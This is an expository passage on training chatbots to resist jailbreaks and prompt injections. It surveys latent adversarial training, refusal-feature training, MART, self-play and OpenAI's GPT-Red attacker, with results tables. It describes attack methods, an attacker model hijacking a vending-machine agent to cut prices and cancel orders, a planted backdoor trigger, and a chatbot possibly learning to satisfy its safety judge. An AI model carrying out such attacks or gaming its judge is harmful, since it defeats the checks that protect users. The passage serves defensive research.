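latent: *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ)

The latent version starts with an ordinary training example. A gradient-guided search looks for the small change to the model's activations on that example that most pushes the model towards a wrong answer, and training then adjusts the model to answer correctly despite the change. The search can produce activations that no real message would cause. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage because it may expose failures that are hard to find by searching through messages.

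They tested the method on three tasks. For image recognition, they used 18 kinds of attack absent from training and measured the balance between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack. Latent training improved this balance by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. On the injury-detection task from Ziegler and colleagues' project, which they tested with human-written attacks, latent training's improvement was only 1.1% greater. The third task was to make a Llama 2 chatbot less likely to produce harmful text. Latent training on harmless replies usually matched or beat ordinary adversarial training, but this test didn't include jailbreaks.

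The evidence for language was therefore much thinner than for images. The ordinary adversarial training in the language tests also changed the numerical codes for words rather than the words themselves, so the comparison wasn't with a typical fix based on found attacks. Results depended on which layer the researchers chose, and in some cases training of either kind strengthened a hidden trigger they had planted in a model. Casper and colleagues left the change to activations undirected, so it could push the model towards any mistake. A later version, described in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), aims the changes at particular harmful behaviours.

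Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) targets a chatbot's "refusal feature". *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) defines this feature as the average difference between the chatbot's activations for harmful and harmless requests, much like Ball and colleagues' harmfulness direction. Successful attacks from four methods all moved activations away from this feature. When the researchers set the feature back to its usual level for harmful requests, most of the attacks stopped working.

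The training makes the chatbot practise refusing without that signal:

1. Every four training steps, the program runs 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests through the chatbot and calculates *r*, the average activations for the harmful ones minus the average for the harmless ones.
2. It gives the chatbot a harmful request and, some of the time, removes the part of the activations *h* that lies along *r*. The result is *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*, where *u* is *r* scaled to a length of 1.
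3. It adjusts the chatbot to make a refusal more likely even though the signal is missing.
4. It also trains the chatbot to answer harmless requests helpfully, without changing their activations.

After training, the chatbot runs normally, with nothing removed. The training data contained harmful requests but no examples of the four attack methods tested. For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained other copies on the same data without removing the refusal feature. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three automated judges.

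| Model and attack | Before | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GCG | 27.1% | 28.3% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, PAIR | 29.9% | 29.1% | 11.5% |
| Mistral 7B, GCG | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B, PAIR | 69.7% | 43.4% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 7B, GCG | 61.4% | 54.7% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 7B, PAIR | 38.4% | 29.5% | 8.8% |

ReFAT cut the success rates of GCG and PAIR by half or more on every model. The two attacks produce very different text, and training R2D2 on GCG had left it weak against PAIR, so this is the kind of transfer to expect if the attacks share a mechanism. Ordinary refusal training made no difference to either attack on Llama 3, so the extra examples of refusal can't be the main cause of the improvement there. But on Gemma, ReFAT did no better than ordinary refusal training against human-written jailbreaks, which succeeded 9.9% of the time with either.

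Other results in the same comparison make it less clear that the refusal feature is what matters. Yu and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model with targeted latent adversarial training, and another whose training changed the numerical codes for words. Neither method removes the refusal feature, but GCG succeeded against these models only 9.1% and 11.8% of the time, slightly less often than against ReFAT. ReFAT did better against PAIR, which succeeded against the other two models 20.7% and 16.1% of the time. Training with disturbed activations may help regardless of which disturbance a developer chooses, perhaps because the model learns to recognise harm from several clues at once.

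ReFAT's clearest advantage was against an attacker who could remove the refusal feature directly. This attack worked 53.3% of the time on the original Llama 3, 45% after latent adversarial training, and 10.4% after ReFAT. It requires control of the model's internals, so it matters mainly for models anyone can download.

The remaining failures fit Wei and colleagues' explanation. Some successful GCG attacks made the chatbot answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues had calculated the refusal feature from requests in ordinary English, and they suggest using more varied requests. So training against a mechanism can still leave gaps, because developers have to measure the mechanism on some set of examples.

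The side effects looked small. Mistral's compliance with borderline harmless requests fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, and the other two models barely changed. But the training data included 150 requests from the same collection as the 100 test requests, so over-refusal could be higher on requests from other sources.

These tests used standard versions of GCG and PAIR, not versions redesigned to defeat ReFAT. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks completely broke Circuit Breakers, a related defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful requests. An attacker who knew about ReFAT could start with other languages and styles, where it has known weaknesses.

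### What image classifiers suggest

Image recognition researchers ran into the same problem earlier and could study it more precisely because they could define each kind of attack mathematically. One common attack makes a tiny change to every pixel. Another can concentrate its changes on a few pixels, as long as the total change stays within a limit.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that resisting one kind of attack can require giving up resistance to another. The proof uses a simple task with one strong clue to the right answer and many weak ones. An attack that makes tiny changes everywhere can reverse all the weak clues but not the strong one, so it defeats a classifier that relies on the weak clues. An attack that makes a single large change can reverse the strong clue but hardly affects the total of the weak ones, so it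 defeats a classifier that relies on the strong clue. No classifier for this task can do better than chance on average across the two attacks.

The same conflict appeared with real images, though it was less extreme. A classifier trained against tiny changes to every pixel was right 71.0% of the time under that attack, but only 16.4% of the time when the attacker could choose either kind of attack. Tramèr and Boneh reduced the problem by training a classifier on both kinds, but it still did worse than separate classifiers. Some mixtures of two attacks then did more damage than either alone, as with the combined jailbreaks.

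Stronger training against one attack can reduce protection against others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained classifiers against increasingly large changes to every pixel and tested them on six other attacks, including artificial fog and snow. They scored the results so that 100 roughly matches a classifier trained for the attack being tested. As the training changes became eight times as large, the score on the training attack rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while the average on the other six fell from 42.3 to 31.8. A classifier with no adversarial training averaged 14.0, so training with the largest changes still helped against unseen attacks, but less than training with the smallest. A companion paper, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), also found that resistance to one kind of attack sometimes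 reduced resistance to another. *Position* (2024) noted that knowing a classifier resists one attack still gives researchers little basis for predicting which others it will resist.

A chatbot differs from an image classifier in ways that weaken the comparison. A classifier has to name the right object under every attack, and different attacks can destroy different clues it needs. A chatbot can refuse a harmful request in any form, and learning to refuse requests in Base64 doesn't obviously make it worse at refusing those framed as role-play. The main tradeoff for a chatbot is between refusing attacks and answering harmless messages. Wei and colleagues also point out that jailbreaks draw out abilities a model already has, whereas attacks on classifiers cause mistakes.

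Language attacks are also harder to define. A developer can measure how much each pixel has changed but has no similar measure of how far apart two sentences are in meaning, and changing one word can turn an insult into a compliment. However, people can usually read a jailbreak and work out its strategy, which lets them write imitations in a way they can't for a pattern of pixel changes. Peng and colleagues produced hundreds of useful imitations from one example this way.

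Experiments on language models have so far given mixed results on whether one fix weakens another. Ming and colleagues' fixes usually helped slightly against threats the model hadn't been trained on, but Ehghaghi and colleagues found that a safety-trained Qwen3-4B was more vulnerable to the GCG attack than the original model. Developers who train a model on a new kind of attack therefore need to retest it on the old kinds too, including those it resisted before any fix.

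## Training the chatbot against an attacker that keeps learning

Once a chatbot resists every attack on a fixed list of found attacks, more training on that list teaches it little, even if other attacks still work. Developers can instead keep searching during training for attacks that work on the current version of the chatbot. R2D2 was trained this way, but the search method, GCG, did not improve during training. Later projects use a second language model as the attacker and train it alongside the chatbot.

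### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of such training as a single formula. They were working on image classifiers:

min<sub>θ</sub> E[ max<sub>δ ∈ *S*</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here θ is the classifier's parameters, *x* is an image and *y* is its correct label. The loss *L* is high when the classifier gets the image wrong. The attacker may add any change δ from a set *S*, such as all changes that shift each pixel by at most a small amount. E is the average over images.

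The inner part of the formula (max) is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each image that makes *L* largest. The outer part (min) is the training, which chooses the parameters that keep this worst-case *L* as low as possible on average. For a chatbot, *x* would be a request, δ a way of rewording or disguising it, and *L* would be high when the reply is harmful.

The worst attack depends on the parameters θ, so it can change whenever they do. Suppose the museum's chatbot has learned not to call visitors idiots when someone asks who annoys it. A different question is now the most damaging, and training has to find it to make further progress. Training on a fixed list of attacks skips this search and keeps using attacks that were the worst for an earlier version of the chatbot.

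If the worst-case loss is close to zero for every image, no allowed attack can succeed. This guarantee covers only the changes in *S*, and it assumes that the search finds the worst of them. Mądry and colleagues searched with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss most and moves back into *S* whenever a step leaves it. They started it from 100,000 random points for each of several images, and the final losses for each image were always similar. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that other gradient-guided searches wouldn't find anything much worse.

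Under the strongest attacks tested, a classifier of handwritten digits was right more than 89% of the time, but a classifier of small colour photographs was right only 46% of the time, even though the attack was so clearly defined. Later tests with fog and snow showed that changes outside *S* are a separate problem.

A chatbot's developers can't search every possible message, so they replace the inner maximum with the worst attack their attacker can find in the time available. Training then protects the chatbot against the kinds of attacks that attacker can find. GCG doesn't produce fluent rewordings, and R2D2 remained weak against them. An attacker that writes ordinary language can find more of the attacks people use, but it will still miss some.

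### Four rounds between two language models

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming, an early attempt to train both a chatbot and its attacker. The researchers began with a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that could follow instructions but had received little safety training. One copy became the chatbot and another became the attacker. The researchers wrote about 2,400 attack prompts, sorted them by topic and style, and used most of them to teach the attacker to turn one prompt into another of the same sort.

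Each round had four steps:

1. The attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked in the previous round.
2. The chatbot answered them, and two automated judges scored each reply, one for safety and the other for helpfulness.
3. The attacker trained on the prompts that had drawn unsafe replies.
4. The chatbot trained on those of its own replies that scored well for both safety and helpfulness.

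The helpfulness score kept the chatbot from learning to refuse everything curtly. In one example, a flat refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it didn't enter the training data.

The table shows the share of replies that the safety judge rated unsafe.

| Prompts | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the researchers' collection | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
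| Human-written attacks collected by Anthropic | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

Unsafe replies fell by 85% on the researchers' own held-out prompts and by 74% on Anthropic's, which other people had written for another purpose. The training therefore carried over well to new human writers. But both test sets were fixed, so the writers could not adapt their prompts to this chatbot's replies.

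The judge that measured the improvement had also selected the training replies. Human annotators saw a smaller improvement, from 17.2% unsafe to 8.0% on the researchers' prompts and from 12.1% to 4.9% on Anthropic's. On the researchers' prompts, the judge flagged almost twice as many failures as the annotators before training, but only 60% as many afterwards. The chatbot may have learned to satisfy this judge. However, the judge flagged only half as many failures as people did for ChatGPT, which had never trained against it, so the judge may instead miss the subtler failures of better-trained models.

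The attacker kept up with the chatbot for one round and then fell behind. Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because too few of its prompts still worked to supply enough training data. A low success rate could mean that the chatbot had few weaknesses left or that the attacker could no longer find them. Human annotators found that the chatbot still failed on 8% of a list of prompts that nobody had adapted to it, which suggests the second explanation. The researchers suggested using other search methods or people at this stage.

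They also tried GCG as the attacker. It drew the most unsafe replies in the first round, but its success dropped sharply after one round of training, and training on its attacks did little to improve the chatbot's safety on the held-out prompts. This fits the results for R2D2.

### One model playing both sides

In *MART*, the chatbot changed only between rounds. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, removed the delay by having one model play both attacker and defender, with reinforcement learning updating it continuously. They describe the game with another min-max formula:

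min<sub>attacker</sub> max<sub>defender</sub> E[ *r*(attack, reply) ]

The reward *r* runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the reply is good, so here the defender maximises it and the attacker minimises it.

They prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender's reply to every prompt has a reward of at least zero, which counts as safe. The proof relies on the defender always being able to refuse, which earns exactly zero, so its average reward at equilibrium can't be negative. If any prompt led to a negative reward, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, and the game wouldn't be at equilibrium.

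This guarantee applies even to prompts that nobody has tried, but it describes an equilibrium that real training may never reach. It assumes that the attacker could switch to any prompt, and "safe" means only that the reward model scored the reply as safe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach, and use the theorem mainly as a reason to train both sides.

The attacker received equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. It disguised the harmful ones and made the harmless ones look suspicious. It won if the defender helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one, so a defender that refused everything would lose half the time. The attacker also lost reward if its rewriting changed whether a request was harmful.

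They then tested the trained models with three search methods that were not used in training, including AutoDAN, which automatically searches for better-worded jailbreaks, and X-Teaming, which uses language models to plan an attack over several messages. The table shows attack success rates before and after self-play.

| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
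| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

Self-play cut PAIR's success by 39% to 51%, far more than the 18% that R2D2 achieved after training on GCG. The two larger models improved much less against X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages. The training game consisted of one message and one reply, so its attacker could not build up an attack gradually. A gap like this is to be expected when the attacker's search during training can't reach a whole class of attacks.

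To find out how much the learning attacker contributed, the researchers also trained the 14-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of attacks. On one collection of disguised harmful requests, the original model failed 16.9% of the time, the model trained on fixed attacks 12.2%, and the self-play model 8.0%. On another, the rates were 74.2%, 50.5% and 37.2%. But on a set of human-written role-play jailbreaks, training on fixed attacks worked about as well as self-play (10.4% and 10.6%, down from 21.7%). A learning attacker therefore seems to help, but not with every kind of attack. The main results for PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming compare self-play only with the original models, so they don't show how it would compare with training on fixed attacks.

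The self-play model answered 96.3% of borderline harmless questions, about the same as before. Latent adversarial training, which the researchers ran for comparison, stopped nearly all harmful replies from a Llama 3.1 model, but the share of borderline harmless questions the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

### How GPT-Red learns

OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models. The attacker started out as GPT-5.5. It trained on both jailbreaks and prompt injections, but mostly on injections. *GPT-Red* describes the training as a repeated sequence:

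1. The training program picks a task, a defender, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to send out private data.
2. It chooses a place where a real attacker might be able to put text, such as a web page or the body of an email.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at what happened and revises it. It submits a final version when it is satisfied.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't control. A rejected attack earns no reward.
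5. The defender continues its task with the submitted attack in place.
6. The program scores both sides and updates both.

For prompt injections, the two rewards aren't exact opposites, since a defender that resists the attack but abandons the user's task also fails. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker is trained to raise this score, and the defender is trained to lower it by refusing or answering safely. The checks also throw out attacks that are only requests to translate harmful material they already contain, because the reply would give the attacker nothing substantially new.

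Letting the attacker revise its drafts helps the inner search find attacks it would otherwise miss. In one experiment, an attacker that refined its attack after each query succeeded more often than one that made the same number of separate attempts.

OpenAI also compared three attackers for training a smaller defender. The first was untrained and wrote its attacks without testing them. The second was also untrained but could test and revise its attacks. The third learned through self-play. The defender trained against the third attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out direct prompt injections, which come from the user instead of a document. This is better evidence for self-play than a comparison between two OpenAI products, because the products differ in many other ways.

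### Keeping the attacker from repeating itself

When OpenAI first ran self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a few strategies. Reinforcement learning rewards an attack that works, even if the attacker has used it many times before. An attacker that always faces the same defender can also memorize one strong attack without examining the defender.

Liu and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. The attacker used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks and kept writing about disinformation campaigns even when it started from requests on other subjects. With self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks. Years earlier, Perez and colleagues' question-writer had lost variety in the same way.

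OpenAI's solution was to have the attacker face many defenders, including some that strongly resisted particular kinds of attack. An attack that beats one defender may fail against the next, so the attacker earns more reward by probing each one for its particular weakness. In a trial with nine defenders, attacks found against one didn't always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender.

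Adding defenders helps less if they all share a weakness, because an attack on that weakness would still earn a reward every time. The full training run apparently used only OpenAI's own models. Angell and colleagues' work on jailbreaks suggests that similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks, so a more varied set of defenders might have led the attacker to find more varied attacks.

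GPT-Red could still attack systems it hadn't trained on. OpenAI gave it scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to the announcement of *GPT-Red*, it found a working attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also broke into the controls of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. The paper adds that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

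### How GPT-5.6 handled attacks left out of its training

OpenAI used GPT-Red's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026, and kept several kinds of test material out of training.

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's stronger attacks, and withheld datasets and domains | Stronger attacks, unfamiliar tasks, and the whole field of agentic coding | It resisted more than 50% on every test, and 89% on the best |
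| A fresh exercise by GPT-Red | Attacks written against GPT-5.6 itself, in the competition's scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks from the competition | Human authors | No real successes, and one that the judge had misgraded |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | New examples of a known class | It resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first row shows the weakest results and is probably the most informative. OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also withheld one dataset from each broad area of use. GPT-5.6 became more robust on these tests during training, so some of what it learned from weaker attacks and other tasks carried over, but up to half of the attacks still worked on the hardest tests. Some apparent failures are due to wrong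 labels and ambiguous cases, which OpenAI says keep any model from a perfect score. An ordinary attacker would also succeed less often than these attacks, which were selected for their strength.

In the fresh exercise, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, so the test was much harder than replaying old attacks. But GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red, which had finished its training before GPT-5.6 existed. In terms of the min-max objective, the test used much the same inner search as training, though in new scenarios. A low success rate shows that GPT-5.6 can resist most of GPT-Red's attacks. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 would resist an attacker that uses different methods, or the successor that OpenAI plans to train against GPT-5.6 next.

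The rate is also an average per attempt, and real attackers can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on an older Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time, but attackers succeeded in 33.6% of cases within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been 99% (1 − 0.953<sup>100</sup>), so some cases were evidently much harder to break than others. GPT-5.6's rate would probably also grow with more attempts, though not necessarily as fast. It starts much lower, with 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeding.

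The human attacks are valuable because they come from outside OpenAI's training process, but people wrote them months before GPT-5.6 appeared and couldn't adapt them to it. People had also succeeded against GPT-5.1 in only 13% of the scenarios, so an older model would probably have resisted many of the attacks too.

The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% is the largest improvement, but it probably doesn't measure protection against an unseen class of attack. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this class, in which text on a web page, for example, imitates the defender's private reasoning. OpenAI had trained each new model on attacks from such early versions since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (the paper and the announcement differ), so GPT-5.6 had probably been trained on similar examples. The result shows that training can fix a serious vulnerability almost completely once an attacker has found it. GPT-5.1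 is also several releases older than GPT-5.6, so other changes in training may have contributed.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and didn't become robust by refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI also acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks that use images, and attacks spread over several messages.

### Jailbreaks and human testers

GPT-5.6 improved mostly against the kinds of attack that its attacker practised during training. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the largest version of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 91.0% of known injections in search results and function calls, compared with 69.7% for GPT-5.4. Against jailbreaks that adapt over several messages, it did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an update released in August, again found jailbreak resistance similar to that of recent models.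 The jailbreak test leaves out the filters that protect the product, and OpenAI regards the results as only a rough guide.

Offensive replies didn't change much either. On difficult examples of hateful content, GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable replies 98.2% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5 and 80.8% for GPT-5.1. That test left little room for improvement, so we can't use it to tell whether practice with prompt injections also makes a model less likely to insult people. By replaying real conversations with the new model, OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 per 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment.

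OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks with automated methods, using more than 700,000 GPU hours. The best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10.0% of a set of hacking tasks despite the model's safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that same jailbreak succeeded on 0%.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between rounds. In every round, the institute found new universal jailbreaks for hacking requests, often within hours. Some of them kept working through long tasks such as developing an exploit. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

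The institute's testers could read the exact wording of the rules, see the monitoring model's reasoning about each message, and learn at once whether a filter had flagged it. Real attackers lack this access and would probably need longer to succeed. The testers used jailbreaks against the whole system, so their success is consistent with the results on prompt injection, but it shows that GPT-5.6's robustness to one kind of attack is a poor guide to its robustness to another.

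OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, a later model, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions, and credits new training techniques. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of jailbreaks for hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further training could therefore reduce the earlier weakness. But these are again the developer's own tests, and interpreting the higher refusal rate also requires the rate for harmless security work, because a model can refuse more attacks simply by refusing more requests of every kind.

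### Whether the gains last in the next model

Robustness can also fall from one model to the next. A new model may differ in design, training text and safety training, so it doesn't automatically keep what its predecessor learned.

In a prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder. None of 129 attacks on browser agents succeeded against Opus 5, though the true success rate could still be about 2.3%. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

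The change was larger in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026). One of its attacks sends a single persuasive message and does not adapt to the reply. It succeeded on 0.42% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 but 7.63% against the newer Fable 5.1, where it did almost as well as TAP's search, which takes much more compute. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judges rated the reply harmful.

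*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) followed one family of models for longer. Mitra attacked four generations of Google's Gemma with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and recombines its best attacks. To keep the search from producing only one kind of attack, the program kept the best one for each of 288 combinations of attack strategy, encoding and type of harm. OpenAI's many defenders address the same problem, but this method forces variety directly. Mitra ran the search three times per model.

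| | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Replies that weren't refusals | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Success of plain harmful requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

The attack success rate is the share of saved attacks that drew a harmful reply. An earlier version of the paper reported attack success rates of 68.7% for Gemma 3 and 33.9% for Gemma 4, but those figures also include harmless replies that weren't refusals.

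Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in all three runs, and when Mitra sent plain requests with no search. Three runs per model are too few for statistical significance. The cause is unclear because the models differ in size and Gemma 3 was the first that could process images. Mitra suspects that adding images disrupted the earlier safety training, but Gemma 4 can process them too and had the lowest rate of all.

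The judge is another source of doubt. A larger model agreed with only 34 of 46 replies that it had labelled harmful.

The average for Gemma 4 also combines very different results for different kinds of harm. Attacks seeking help with cybercrime succeeded 83% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2% on Gemma 4, but attacks seeking misinformation succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma 4, compared with 17% on Gemma 2. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) found similar differences between attack methods when it ran 30 attacks on ten models. Some newer models resisted most of the attacks but were severely vulnerable to a few.

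Mitra then replayed each generation's saved attacks on the others. Only 4.5% to 6.7% of the attacks found on other generations worked on Gemma 3, while a new search succeeded 33.7% of the time. A developer who tested Gemma 3 only by replaying old attacks would have thought it quite safe and missed the setback.

Attacks found on later generations rarely worked on Gemma 1 either (4.7% to 7.9%), although nobody could have trained Gemma 1 to resist attacks that didn't exist yet. Developers therefore have to rerun the search on a new generation to find out whether it has kept its predecessor's protection.
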